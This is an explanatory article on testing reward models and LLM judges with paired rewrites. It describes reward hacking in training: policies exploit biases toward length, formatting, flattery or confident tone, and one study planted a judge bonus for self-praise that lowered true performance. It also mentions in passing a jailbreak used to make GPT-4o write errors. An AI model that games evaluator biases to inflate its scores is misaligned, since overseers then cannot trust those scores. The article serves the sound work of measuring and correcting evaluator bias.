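# Testing reward models and LLM judges with paired rewrites: does presentation change the score?

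## What the test is and the ideas behind it

Paired-rewrite testing is a way of finding out what an automatic scorer of text responds to. Researchers take an answer, make a second version that differs from it in one chosen respect, run the scorer on both and compare the results. Suppose someone asks why night follows day. Here are two versions of an answer:

> Night follows day because the Earth turns on its axis, carrying each place into and out of sunlight.

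> Night follows day because **the Earth turns on its axis**, carrying each place into and out of sunlight.

Both versions make the same claim in the same words, but the second uses bold type. If the second scores higher, the cause is either the bold type or chance. Some scorers give slightly different results for the same text on different runs, but this variation mostly evens out over a few hundred pairs. A steady gap then measures how much bold type raises the score.

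Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, ran almost exactly this test. They took answers that contained bold type, removed it, and had seven scorers compare the two versions of each answer across 200 pairs. A scorer with no preference would pick the bold version 50% of the time, counting a tie as half a win. GPT-4 Turbo, then a leading language model, picked it 89.5% of the time, and four of the other six scorers picked it more than 95% of the time. Another favoured the plain version, picking the bold one 37.5% of the time.

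Whether such a gap is a fault depends on what the score is for. Bold type can help a reader find the point, and someone grading lecture slides may want it to count. A person has to decide whether the effect that the test measures should be zero. People usually separate content, which is what an answer claims or does, from presentation, which is its wording, length, layout and tone. They can reasonably disagree about where to draw the line.

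### Reward models and LLM judges

An evaluator is any model that scores or ranks answers. Some evaluators are reward models, which developers train on people's preferences or ratings to give answers numerical scores. Others are large language model (LLM) judges, which are general-purpose LLMs with written instructions to score an answer or choose between two.

Developers use reward models to train other language models, pick the best of several candidate answers, and evaluate finished systems (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, *RATE*, 2025). LLM judges score open-ended answers, compare chat assistants, filter data and stand in for human raters (Shin and Sala, *VoirDire*, 2026). Judges are also used in training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes reinforcement learning against a judge's score on a list of written criteria as a standard method for tasks whose answers a program can't check.

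A reward model typically learns from comparisons, because people find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an ideal one. The usual link between those choices and a numerical score is the Bradley-Terry model, which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write as

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)}+e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

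Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the answer that a person chose, $y_l$ the one they rejected, and $r$ the score. Under this formula, the chance that people prefer one answer to another depends only on the gap between the two scores. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 3 about 95%. Training adjusts $r$ to make the choices people made as probable as possible.

These predictions depend only on the gap between the two scores in a pair. Adding 10 to every score would change none of them, so a reward of 4.2 means nothing by itself. If bold type adds 0.2 to the score of the night-and-day answer, the reward model predicts that people would choose the bold version about 55% of the time.

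The formula does not include people's reasons for their choices. If the preferred answers in the data also tend to be longer, a reward model can fit the data partly by scoring length. Length is then a spurious attribute, meaning a feature that goes with high ratings in the data but should not affect the score. Very little data can create one. Zhang and colleagues removed lists from a training set, then added pairs in which the list-formatted answer always won. These pairs made up only 0.7% of the set, but the resulting reward model's rate of choosing lists rose from 51% to 77.5%.

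### Why a small preference matters in training

A 55-to-45 preference for bold type does little harm when an evaluator ranks two finished answers, because most real differences in quality will outweigh it. The preference matters more when developers train another model to maximize the evaluator's score.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they adjust a language model, called the policy, to raise its expected score, minus a penalty of strength $\tau$ for drifting away from the model it started as. Liu and colleagues give the policy that solves this problem exactly:

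$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\tau}\right),$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Divide this expression for the bold version by the same expression for the plain version, and $Z(x)$ cancels. If bold type adds $\delta$ to the score, training multiplies the odds of the bold version by $e^{\delta/\tau}$. With $\delta = 0.2$ and $\tau = 0.1$ the factor is about 7.4, so a model that began by writing the two versions equally often would end up writing the bold one 88% of the time. Halve $\tau$ and the factor is about 55. Real training only approximates this optimum, but a policy can add bold type to any answer on any subject, and doing so is much easier than getting more answers right.

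The same thing happens with length in practice. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), standard reinforcement learning against a length-biased reward doubled the average answer length of an 8-billion-parameter model, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens (word fragments). A variant that rescaled the reward to discount length raised the model's benchmark score from 77.2 to 92.8 with answers of 1,178 tokens, so the model could score well without the extra length. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), ranks exploiting writing style, above all length, as the most common form of reward hacking, which means raising a score without improving the quality it is meant to measure.

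LLM judges can be exploited in the same way. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, treat a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and noise. Nobody can observe these parts separately in ordinary training, so they planted a bias, a bonus of 0.5 for any answer that contained certain words, a blessing, praise of itself or a particular format. They trained a small model in eight settings and tracked the score with and without the bonus. In six settings, the score with the bonus kept rising while the score without it stalled or fell. On a medical benchmark, the model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training with no planted bias, and 36.1 after training with the bonus for self-praise.

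These runs are better evidence that the mechanism exists than of how large its effect usually is, because the planted bonus was as large as the score that counted as completing the task. Wang and colleagues suspect that the two exceptions arose because the model so rarely produced blessings in one kind of task, or the rewarded format in the other, that training had little to reinforce. A bias does no harm in a run where the policy never produces the favored feature. *Rubric Dropout* reports a similar split without a planted bonus. On medical and science questions, scores from the training judge and from a stronger judge rose together at first and then diverged.

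### The counterfactual and its definition

Comparing the average scores of existing answers with and without bold type can give a misleading estimate of bold type's effect. Reber and colleagues explain why, using sentiment as their example. If the negative texts in a collection also contain more typos and sloppier formatting, the difference in averages mixes the effects of all three, and it can be large even when sentiment has no effect on the reward model's score.

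The right comparison is between an answer and its counterfactual, which is the same answer as it would have been with one attribute changed. A collection almost never contains both versions, so someone has to write the missing one. The original and its edited version form a paired rewrite, and the attribute the edit is meant to change is the target attribute.

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, turned the expectation behind such tests into a definition. They call a predictor $f$ counterfactually invariant to $Z$ when, for every choice of $z$ and $z'$,

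$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z')) \quad \text{almost everywhere.}$$

- $f$ is the model under test. For a reward model, it maps a prompt and an answer to a score.
- $Z$ is the attribute that should not influence the score, such as bold type, and $z$ and $z'$ are any two values it can take, such as present and absent.
- $X(z)$ is the text as it would have been had $Z$ been set to $z$, leaving all else fixed. $X(z')$ is its counterpart under the other value.
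- "Almost everywhere" allows exceptions that have probability zero.

This property must hold for every text, so an average can hide a violation. An evaluator that adds 0.3 for bold type on half of all answers and subtracts 0.3 on the other half has an average shift of zero and still fails. Nobody can verify the property in full, because that would require both versions of every possible text. A set of paired rewrites tests it on a sample, and tests it well only if the edits leave everything else unchanged.

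Veitch and colleagues had classifiers of product and film reviews in mind, but their definition applies directly here. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) applies the idea to chat models and points out that the reward model used to train them may itself lack this invariance, since earlier work found that reward models change their preferences when a sentence such as "I am a woman." precedes otherwise identical responses.

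### Two directions

An evaluator's score should stay the same when only the presentation changes, but it should also respond to changes in content. Suppose a third version of the answer says that night happens because the Sun circles the Earth. Its score should be lower than the original's, even though its length, layout and tone are almost the same. A complete test therefore edits presentation and content separately and checks the score after each edit. Without the content edits, an evaluator that gives every answer the same score would pass perfectly.

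In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) measure each direction with a probability. $S$ is the probability that a judge's verdict stays the same after an edit that should not matter, and $R$ is the probability that it changes after an edit that should. A judge that always gives the same verdict has $S = 1$ and $R = 0$, and one that reverses its verdict after any edit has $S = 0$ and $R = 1$. They prove that every combination of values between 0 and 1 is possible, so a judge with a perfect record on presentation tests ($S = 1$) may still miss any share of the edits that should matter. Averaging $S$ and $R$ does not help, because both of these broken judges would score 0.5.

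They then tested seven LLM judges on whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. A typical content edit changed the claim that a method "may improve performance in this basin" to say that it improves performance in all basins. Human annotators, rather than another model, decided which edits changed the correct verdict. With the judges set to comparable levels of invariance, $S$ was 0.945 and $R$ was 0.319. The verdicts almost never changed when they should have stayed the same, but they changed less than a third of the time when they should have.

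Plain errors can give a very different result from overclaiming, which is a subtler fault. *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* (2026) tested a reward derived from a game modelled on the Turing test. For each of four domains, the experimenters took 100 correct answers and used a fixed rule to make each one wrong with a tiny edit, such as swapping the final number in a maths solution. They also added a harmless prefix to both versions. In every domain, making an answer wrong lowered the reward by more than the prefix changed it. The correct version scored higher than the wrong one in 91.5% to 100% of comparisons. An evaluator's sensitivity therefore has to be reported for a particular kind of content edit, and its invariance for a particular kind of presentation edit.

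Two texts will rarely get exactly the same score on a continuous scale, so the test needs a looser standard than equality. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) ask that the scores of equivalent texts be close, and they rely mainly on rankings. Wrapping an answer in quotation marks, for example, keeps its meaning but arguably makes it worse, which could justify a lower score. But if they wrap both the better and the worse answer, the better one should still score higher.

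### Origins in text classification

The method comes from research on text classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, such as positive and negative reviews, or decide whether two questions mean the same thing. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowd workers to reverse the verdict of film reviews with as few changes as possible. A neural network trained on the original reviews classified 79.3% of the originals correctly and 55.7% of the edited ones. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, had experts make similar edits to ten test sets and saw performance fall by up to 25%. They cautioned that such a set can expose a fault but that passing it proves little, because nobody can label every text close to the original. Both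 projects mostly changed content. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, adapted ideas from software testing to build CheckList, a suite that includes invariance tests, where an edit should not change the output, and directional expectation tests, where any change should be in a particular direction. In an invariance test that swapped one place name for another, one commercial sentiment classifier changed its output in 20.8% of cases. In a directional test that added an insult such as "You are lame." to tweets addressed to airlines, the same classifier rated the tweet noticeably more positive in 34.6% of cases.

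People wrote most of the early content edits. In the study by Kaushik and colleagues, each review took about five minutes and cost about 65 cents. Gardner and colleagues doubted that software could take over, since a program that could reliably change the correct answer would usually have to be able to do the task already. Language models gradually became capable enough. Polyjuice (2021) adapted GPT-2 to produce variations of a sentence on command. *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* (2022) compared it with a large language model and found leftover placeholders such as "BLANK" in some of Polyjuice's output. By 2024, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could write contrast sets that stayed close to the originals in both meaning and wording, according to *Zero-shot LLM-guided Counterfactual Generation* (2024). Reber and colleagues then had GPT-4o rewrite answers to test reward models,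 and Shin and Sala had one of the judges on their panel write many of the edits used to test the whole panel. GPT-4o nearly always corrects typos, whatever it is told to change. Because of unintended changes like this, Reber and colleagues rewrite each answer twice and compare the two rewrites.

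## Deciding which features should not affect the score

Before a test begins, someone has to decide which features should not affect the score. Correlations in the data can't settle this, because they don't show whether changing a feature should change the label. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, explains why with a toy collection of restaurant reviews. Suppose that most reviews of pizza are positive and most reviews of sushi are negative. The word "pizza" then predicts a positive review, although swapping it for "sushi" in any one review would not change the verdict. Suppose also that "wasn't" appears equally often in positive and negative reviews. It predicts nothing on its own, yet changing "the pizza was delicious" to "the pizza wasn't delicious" reverses the verdict. Eisenstein concludes that nobody can usefully define "spurious" without knowledge of the task.

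Collecting more human preferences would not help decide which features should affect the score. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) points out that many different reward functions fit the same human choices, however many choices there are. A feature that should not affect the score can therefore be indistinguishable in the data from one that should.

### Three parts of a text

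Veitch and colleagues give the analyst a way to reason about it. To the text $X$ and the attribute $Z$ in their definition of invariance, they add a label $Y$, such as the rating people give. They then divide the text into three parts by cause and effect:

- $X_Z^{\perp}$ is the part that the attribute does not affect. It may affect the label.
- $X_Y^{\perp}$ is the part that does not affect the label. The attribute may affect it.
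- $X_{Y\wedge Z}$ is the part that the attribute affects and that also affects the label.

Suppose the attribute is length, and we compare the answer about night and day with a longer version. Both versions contain the claim that the Earth turns on its axis, which belongs to $X_Z^{\perp}$. The longer one might open by remarking that people have wondered about this for centuries, which is filler and belongs to $X_Y^{\perp}$. It might also add that one turn takes about 24 hours. This detail is there only because the answer is longer, and it makes the answer better, so it belongs to $X_{Y\wedge Z}$. Veitch and colleagues give a similar example, in which an enthusiastic reviewer writes a longer and more detailed review and readers find it more helpful as a result.

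An attribute and a label can also go together when neither affects the other. If books get warmer reviews than clothes, and book buyers click "helpful" more readily, then warmth and helpfulness will be associated even if warmth helps nobody. Veitch and colleagues call the association between $Y$ and $Z$ purely spurious when

$$Y \perp X \mid X_Z^{\perp}, Z.$$

Once you know the attribute's value and the part of the text it does not affect, the rest of the text carries no further information about the label. Bold type would meet this condition if it did not help the reader, but length does not meet it, because the added detail is informative.

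This distinction determines whether invariance is worth having. Suppose developers train a scorer on one collection of texts and use it on others, where the causes stay the same but the non-causal association between attribute and label may be stronger, weaker or reversed. They want the scorer with the best worst-case result across all such collections. Theorem 4.4 in the paper by Veitch and colleagues shows that this is not, in general, the best invariant scorer. An invariant scorer has to discard $X_{Y\wedge Z}$, even when that part is useful in every collection. For example, a scorer that can't respond to anything that comes with length can't reward the 24-hour detail. The two scorers are the same when the association is purely spurious and the way the data arose meets some further conditions.

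How much is lost by making the score ignore an attribute therefore depends on how the analyst defines that attribute. A score that ignores length altogether also ignores a good deal of useful detail, but one that ignores only words that add no information misses almost none. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) use a narrow definition. They gave five reward models school maths problems, each with a wrong solution (184 words on average) and a correct solution in two versions (171 and 477 words on average). They required only that a model choose the correct solution equally often in either version, and they say explicitly that they do not want the score to ignore length everywhere. The oldest of the five models favoured the long version. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, overcorrected and scored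 the long version lower, sometimes below a short wrong solution.

### Making the decision

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, define two probabilities that help decide whether a feature should matter. A feature's necessity is the probability that changing it would change the correct label. Its sufficiency is the probability that adding it to a text that lacks it would produce the label. A director's name in a film review scores low on both, so a classifier should ignore it. The word "not" rarely settles the verdict by itself, but removing it often reverses the verdict, so an invariance test would penalise a classifier for correctly responding to the change.

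For a feature like "not", Joshi and colleagues suggest keeping the feature fixed and varying the rest, to see whether the classifier relies on that feature alone. They warn that the result depends heavily on what else varies. For example, they tested whether a classifier treats one sentence as following from another merely because the two share most of their words. On pairs where the sentence did not follow, the classifier was right 56.2% of the time on one test set and 93.6% on another.

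For an evaluator of answers, these ideas suggest a procedure:

1. Describe an edit, not a feature: "put existing phrases in bold", say, or "add sentences that repeat earlier ones".
2. Write down what the score is for and who will read the answers.
3. Ask whether this edit alone would change an informed reader's verdict on a good answer, and whether it could rescue a bad one. If neither, the evaluator should ignore it.
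4. Look for anything of value that the edit brings with it. Either narrow the edit until that is gone, or test it as a change of content.
5. Choose how strict to be, and record the choice before running the evaluator. Once a gap of 0.2 is on the screen, it is easy to think of reasons why 0.2 is fine.

Some developers have written down part of this decision. According to *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026), OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, sets defaults for honesty, factuality and style, among other things. Anyone testing an evaluator for one of these models can start from those defaults.

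### How strict to be

The strictest requirement is equal scores, or as near to equal as the evaluator's noise allows:

$$r(x,\tilde y) \approx r(x,y),$$

where $\tilde y$ is the edited answer. It suits edits that no reader could care about. Wu and colleagues, for example, replace some Latin letters with characters from other alphabets that look the same on the page.

A looser requirement is that the ranking of two answers should survive when both get the same edit:

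$$r(x,\tilde y_w) > r(x,\tilde y_l) \quad\text{exactly when}\quad r(x,y_w) > r(x,y_l).$$

Wu and colleagues rely mainly on this requirement because many of their edits, such as putting quotation marks around an answer, keep the meaning but make the style worse. They also rename the variables in programs and strip out the spacing, which leaves the programs working but hard to read. This requirement can't detect a uniform bonus, because the bonus cancels out. An evaluator that added 2 points to every answer containing bold type would pass, but it would still put a bold wrong answer above a plain right one whenever the real difference between them was less than 2 points.

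The loosest requirement allows a feature to affect the score, but no more than it affects informed readers' judgements. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) built pairs of answers that differed mainly in one of five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. For each feature, they collected three human judgements on each of 100 pairs. They define a model's skew as the share of pairs in which it prefers the version with more of the feature, and argue that it should be close to the human skew rather than to 50%. But a model can match the human skew and still disagree with people about every pair. This happens if people prefer the longer version in one half of the pairs and the model prefers it in the other half, because both skews are then 50%. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore also report the miscalibration rate, the share of pairs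 where the model's choice differs from that of most people.

Passing the ranking test does not guarantee passing this one. The 2-point bonus for bold type, which the ranking test can't detect, would produce a skew far larger than any of the figures for humans.

### Hedging

Whether expressions of uncertainty should affect the score depends on what the score is for. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested five LLM judges, all old by now, on 2,000 answers to factual questions. Each judge saw a reference answer and had to mark the given answer correct or incorrect. The experimenters added phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", which left the answer unchanged. On correct answers written by GPT-4, the hedge cut the accuracy of the smallest judge, Llama-3-8B, from 95.0% to 47.8%, and that of GPT-4o from 92.7% to 73.7%. On incorrect answers, the same hedge raised Llama-3-8B's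 accuracy from 46.8% to 87.2%, because the judge marked more hedged answers wrong whether or not they were correct. GPT-4 Turbo was the exception, and became slightly more willing to accept hedged answers. The hedge barely affected people given the same task, who were 87.3% accurate on plain answers and 87.0% accurate on hedged ones.

Here the verdict should stay the same, because the judge's only job was to check an answer against a reference. A second experiment is harder to interpret. A larger Llama judge preferred GPT-4o's answers to GPT-3.5's 58.6% of the time, but only 22.8% of the time after the experimenters added hedges to GPT-4o's answers. A drop that large is hard to defend, although a judge of overall quality has some reason to penalize these hedges. Readers who want to act on an answer learn something from "I'm not sure", and the experimenters added the hedges regardless of whether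 GPT-4o had reason for doubt.

A hedge that tracks the real chance of error is content. Suppose an evaluator gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, whatever confidence the answer expresses. As *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) notes, such a reward carries no penalty for misstating confidence. One of the alternatives in that paper, in its simplest version, gives an answer with stated confidence $c$ and true probability $p$ of being right an expected reward of

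$$E(c,p) = \frac{(1+p)\ln(1+c) - c}{2\ln 2 - 1}.$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $c$ to zero gives $c = p$, so stating one's true confidence gives the highest expected score. At $p = 0.6$, stating 60% confidence gives an average score of 0.39, while claiming certainty gives 0.28. An evaluator that ignores stated confidence cannot create this incentive.

Fein and colleagues use this idea to define how a reward model capable of judging the question should rank answers. A direct correct answer should score at least as high as a hedged correct one, which should score at least as high as a hedged wrong one, with the direct wrong answer last. All five reward models they tested preferred the direct wrong answer to the hedged wrong one. When the correct answer was hedged, the models' accuracy in choosing it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%.

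Some hedges may be worth penalising, because a model in training can learn to make vague statements that are hard to mark wrong. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), which trains models to caption images, gives each caption an allowance of uncertain phrases that increases with its length, then multiplies the reward by about 0.905 for each phrase over the allowance. Five extra phrases reduce the reward to about 61% of its value. The allowance is meant to avoid penalising occasional, natural doubt.

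### Other hard cases

For each of eight kinds of edit, the table gives the arguments for and against letting it affect the score, and a requirement that seems reasonable when the score is for general helpfulness. Any requirement in the last column can change if the score has a different purpose.

| Edit | Why ignore it | Why count it | Reasonable requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding typos | The reader can still recover every claim | They slow reading, and one in a dose or a command changes the content | Unchanged ranking |
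| Adding headings or bold type | The words are the same | They help a reader find the point | Effect no larger than readers show |
| Adding length without information | Nothing new has arrived | It wastes time, though repetition can help a learner | No gain; a small loss is acceptable |
| Adding a hedge | The answer underneath is the same | It tells the reader how far to rely on it | A smaller penalty for wrong answers, and at most a small cost for right ones |
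| Adding citations | A reference can lend authority without supporting the claim | A real one lets the reader check | Treat as content: reward support, penalise invention |
| Adding politeness | Courtesy does not make a claim truer | Tone is part of the job in a reply to a complaint or to someone in distress | Effect no larger than readers show |
| Changing dialect | The claims are the same, and a lower score penalises a group of speakers | The user may have asked for a particular variety | Equal scores, unless the request specifies one |
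| Naming an author | The text is the same | Credentials are evidence when the reader can't check a claim | Equal scores when judging the text itself |

Wu and colleagues expect typos to leave the score unchanged, because people cope well with scrambled letters. But one of their edits swaps neighbouring letters in half of all words, which would annoy most readers, and they allow for this in the ranking test by damaging both answers. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, treat spelling mistakes as errors that any answer should avoid, but these were too rare in their sample to show how much readers mind them.

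Politeness can become flattery, where evaluators and people differ more. In the study by Bharadwaj and colleagues, LLM judges chose the more flattering answer about 75% to 85% of the time, and people chose it about half the time. Dialect raises a fairness concern. Veitch and colleagues observe that when the attribute is protected, such as race or sex, counterfactual invariance is the same as counterfactual fairness, an existing standard for classifiers. Dialect often marks such an attribute, which is a reason to demand equal scores even if some readers would not.

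In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals and Martin (2025) measured how naming an author affects judgments of style. They paired passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one trivial story in many styles, with GPT-4's attempts at the same styles. They asked 556 people and 13 language models which passage fitted the style better. With true labels, people chose GPT-4's passage 47.8% of the time. With the labels swapped, so that GPT-4's passage appeared under Queneau's name, they chose it 61.5% of the time. The models' rate rose from 29.8% to 64.1%. Authorship has little bearing on whether a passage fits a style such as Cockney, though it may well affect what the passage means to a reader, as some literary critics hold.

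### Can human preference set the allowance?

Readers value presentation, and requiring equal scores for every change of format would ignore that. OpenAI says its formatting guidance is about clarity and usability. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that annotators in a sample of training data chose the answer with lists 65.5% of the time when only one of the two answers used them, though those answers may also have been better in other ways. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), raters tended to prefer scientific texts polished by a language model, especially for clarity, but still preferred the human original in a substantial share of cases.

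People's preferences can set the allowed size of the effect. By that standard, liking lists is a fairly minor fault. The reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested disagreed with most people on about 15% of list pairs, compared with more than half of the pairs for jargon and for vagueness. The share of pairs in which the models preferred the list can't differ from the share in which most people did by more than the rate of disagreement, so the two shares were within about 15 percentage points of each other.

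Under the Bradley-Terry model, if a fraction $p$ of readers prefer the edited version, the reward gap that matches their preference, and can therefore be permitted, is $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), two annotators chose the version in markdown (headings, bullets and bold type) 57% of the time, which would permit a gap of 0.28. But they gave only 60 verdicts, and even if all of them were independent, the margin of error would run from about 44% to 70%, or from a gap of −0.2 to one of 0.8. Narrowing the margin to three percentage points either way would take about a thousand verdicts. The fraction $p$ is best estimated from individual votes, because majority votes exaggerate the preference. If each reader has a 60% chance of preferring bold type, a majority of three will prefer it 65% of the time.

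A more serious difficulty is that people may share the evaluator's bias. Hosking and colleagues used hidden instructions to make language models answer assertively or cautiously, asked crowdworkers to mark errors, and checked 300 examples of each error type themselves. The crowdworkers tended to miss factual errors, especially in assertive answers. They thought cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, but the researchers' own checks found fewer. An evaluator calibrated to these crowdworkers would reproduce their bias toward a confident tone. Calibrating to Haverals and Martin's participants would likewise permit a shift of 13.7 percentage points when the label changes.

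Human preference can reasonably determine how much headings should affect a score for readability, because a reader's reaction is close to being the thing measured. Whether a claim is true is a different matter, since the reaction is then only a measurement, and a poor one if the reader hasn't checked. A score for accuracy should therefore depend on the facts, and tone should have no effect on it. This may also be why hedges hardly affected the people in the 2024 experiment on expressions of uncertainty, who had the reference answer in front of them. The tasks differed in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it indicates that "informed" readers should have the means to check the answer and should not see labels that ought not to affect their ratings.

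Expert judgment alone won't give a single number for how much a feature may change the score. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) treats disagreement among experts as part of what needs to be understood rather than as noise to remove. Where informed readers disagree, giving a range of permitted effects is more honest than averaging their answers.

### Why a training target needs a stricter standard

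If a reward model will be used in training, limiting a feature's effect on the score to the size of its effect on human preferences is not enough, because training magnifies small gaps. A 57% human preference for formatted answers corresponds to a score gap of 0.28. With $\tau = 0.1$, that gap would take a policy from formatting half its answers to formatting 94% of them, including those for the many readers who prefer plain text.

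The ranking requirement gives even less protection. It doesn't cover the comparison between a plain answer and its own formatted version, which is the choice a policy makes in training. It also doesn't constrain the scale of the scores. Lamparth and colleagues point out that two reward models can rank every pair the same way and still produce different policies, since doubling all the scores has the same effect as halving $\tau$. For a training target, two versions that differ only by an edit that should not matter should therefore have nearly equal scores, with any gap small compared with $\tau$. As Theorem 4.4 describes, some readers then lose formatting that would have helped them. Defining the edit narrowly limits this loss.

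Correcting for one feature is not enough, because the correction can change others. Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model against a reward model, with and without a penalty on length. The penalty shortened the answers, but the model also expressed more confidence and got fewer open-ended trivia questions right. Without the penalty, neither confidence nor accuracy changed. They recommend testing any such correction on at least two starting models, either by optimising against the corrected reward or by using it to pick the best of many answers, and reporting the effects on length, confidence, flattery and correctness together.

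## Making the pairs

Once the edit is clearly described, a program with fixed rules or a language model with a written instruction can apply it to a few hundred answers. Rules control exactly what changes, but many produce text that nobody would write. Language models produce natural text, but they also make changes beyond the instruction.

### Ways to rewrite an answer

Wu and colleagues assembled 28 transformations, mostly from earlier research. The table groups the main ones with two other common edits, removing bold type and changing the tone.

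| Method | Examples | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed template | Put ten quotation marks on each side of an answer; add "and true is true" five times at the end | Every original word survives | Real answers rarely look like this |
| Formatting rule | Remove bold type; rename a program's variables | Exact, cheap and repeatable | Works only on features that a program can find |
| Character noise | Swap two neighbouring letters in half of all words; turn "ocean" into "pcean" | Resembles real typing, in any amount | Can corrupt a name or a number |
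| Back-translation | Translate into Spanish and back, five times | Varies the wording without an instruction | Nobody chooses what changes |
| Speech round trip | Convert the text to audio and transcribe it | Imitates dictated text | Loses the layout |
| Language-model rewrite | "Make this answer more formal" | Can change almost any attribute, in fluent text | Often changes other things too |

When a rule can make the edit, using one is usually better. In the maths problems that Wu and colleagues used, every correct solution gave its result in a box and every wrong one gave it under an "Answer" heading, so a reward model could have learned to favour boxed results. Swapping the two formats tests this directly, and a program can do it without changing the reasoning.

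No rule can make an answer more flattering or less confident, so those edits need a language model. Even a paraphrase can change more than intended. Wu and colleagues had Llama-3-70B paraphrase the sentence "Common ocean animals include sharks, whales, and dolphins." The new version began "The ocean is home to a variety of creatures" and then listed the same animals. It had fourteen words instead of eight and left out that these animals are common. If the score changed, the cause could be the wording, the length or the missing claim.

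### The instruction defines the attribute

When a language model does the rewriting, the test measures the effect of whatever the instruction leads the model to change. Reber and colleagues compare two instructions for helpfulness. The first, "Rewrite this response to be more helpful", leaves "helpful" undefined, while the second adds "providing additional relevant information or clarification". The second is more precise, but it largely equates helpfulness with adding material. A reward model that merely gives longer answers higher scores would then appear to reward helpfulness.

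Suppose the target attribute is length without added information. A weak instruction would be:

> Make this answer longer.

Given the night-and-day answer, a model could obey by adding the useful 24-hour detail. A better instruction rules this out:

> Rewrite this answer at about twice its length by restating points it already makes. Do not add or remove any fact, example, reason, caveat or step. Keep the layout, the tone and any spelling mistakes. Return only the rewritten answer.

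Now the model might add, "It is this turning that brings each place into the light and takes it out again." The model is asked to keep spelling mistakes because language models tend to correct them.

Telling the model to change nothing else can leave it unclear what should stay the same. Reber and colleagues had GPT-4o turn negative film reviews positive. One original review called the film the worst and gave it a low rating of 2. The rewrite called it the best but kept the 2. An evaluator might score this rewrite lower because it contradicts itself, regardless of how it scores positive reviews in general. The instruction has to specify whether ratings should change along with the sentiment.

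Reber and colleagues recommend writing an instruction, reading the rewrites it produces, and revising the instruction until the edits look right. It is best to settle both the instruction and how strict to be before seeing any scores.

### Changing the content and keeping the presentation

The reverse edit makes an answer worse in substance while keeping its length, layout and tone. An instruction for it might read:

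> Change one fact that the conclusion depends on, so that the answer is wrong. Keep the layout, the sentence structure and the degree of confidence. Stay within two words of the original length, and do not hint at the change.

Removing a needed step takes more care because it also shortens the answer. A harmless step of the same length can fill the gap. For example, "Switch off the power at the fuse box, then unscrew the old light fitting" could become "Set up a ladder of the right height, then unscrew the old light fitting." Both versions have the same number of words, but the second is unsafe because it omits switching off the power.

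*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which one word makes an answer wrong. The correct answer says that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, and the wrong one says "entanglement" instead. One reward model gave the correct answer 4.48 and the wrong one 4.47. Adding a closing clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics raised the wrong answer's score by 0.19, to 4.66.

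Chat models may resist writing falsehoods on request, so Liu and colleagues used a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's restrictions, to make GPT-4o plant factual errors. Human annotators checked that each error was there. For maths and code, they had GPT-4o attempt each problem several times, then used answer keys and unit tests to find one right attempt and one wrong one. These checks make the labels very reliable, but two separate attempts can differ in much more than the error.

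### Crossing the two edits

Testing presentation and content separately can miss a fault that appears only when they vary together. A crossed design makes every combination. Suppose an evaluator gives these scores to four versions of an answer:

| | Plain | Polished | Gain from polish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound content | 6.0 | 7.0 | 1.0 |
| Flawed content | 4.5 | 6.5 | 2.0 |
| Cost of the flaw | 1.5 | 0.5 | |

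Polish adds 1.0 to the sound answer's score and 2.0 to the flawed answer's score. A tester who polished only sound answers would therefore underestimate the effect of polish on flawed ones by half. Statisticians call this difference an interaction, and measuring it requires all four versions.

The sound answer wins in both columns, so this evaluator passes the requirement that rankings survive when both answers get the same edit. Yet the polished flawed answer beats the plain sound one, because polish adds more to the flawed answer than the flaw costs in plain text:

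$$6.5 - 6.0 = \underbrace{(6.5-4.5)}_{\text{gain from polish}} - \underbrace{(6.0-4.5)}_{\text{cost of the flaw}} = 2.0 - 1.5 = 0.5.$$

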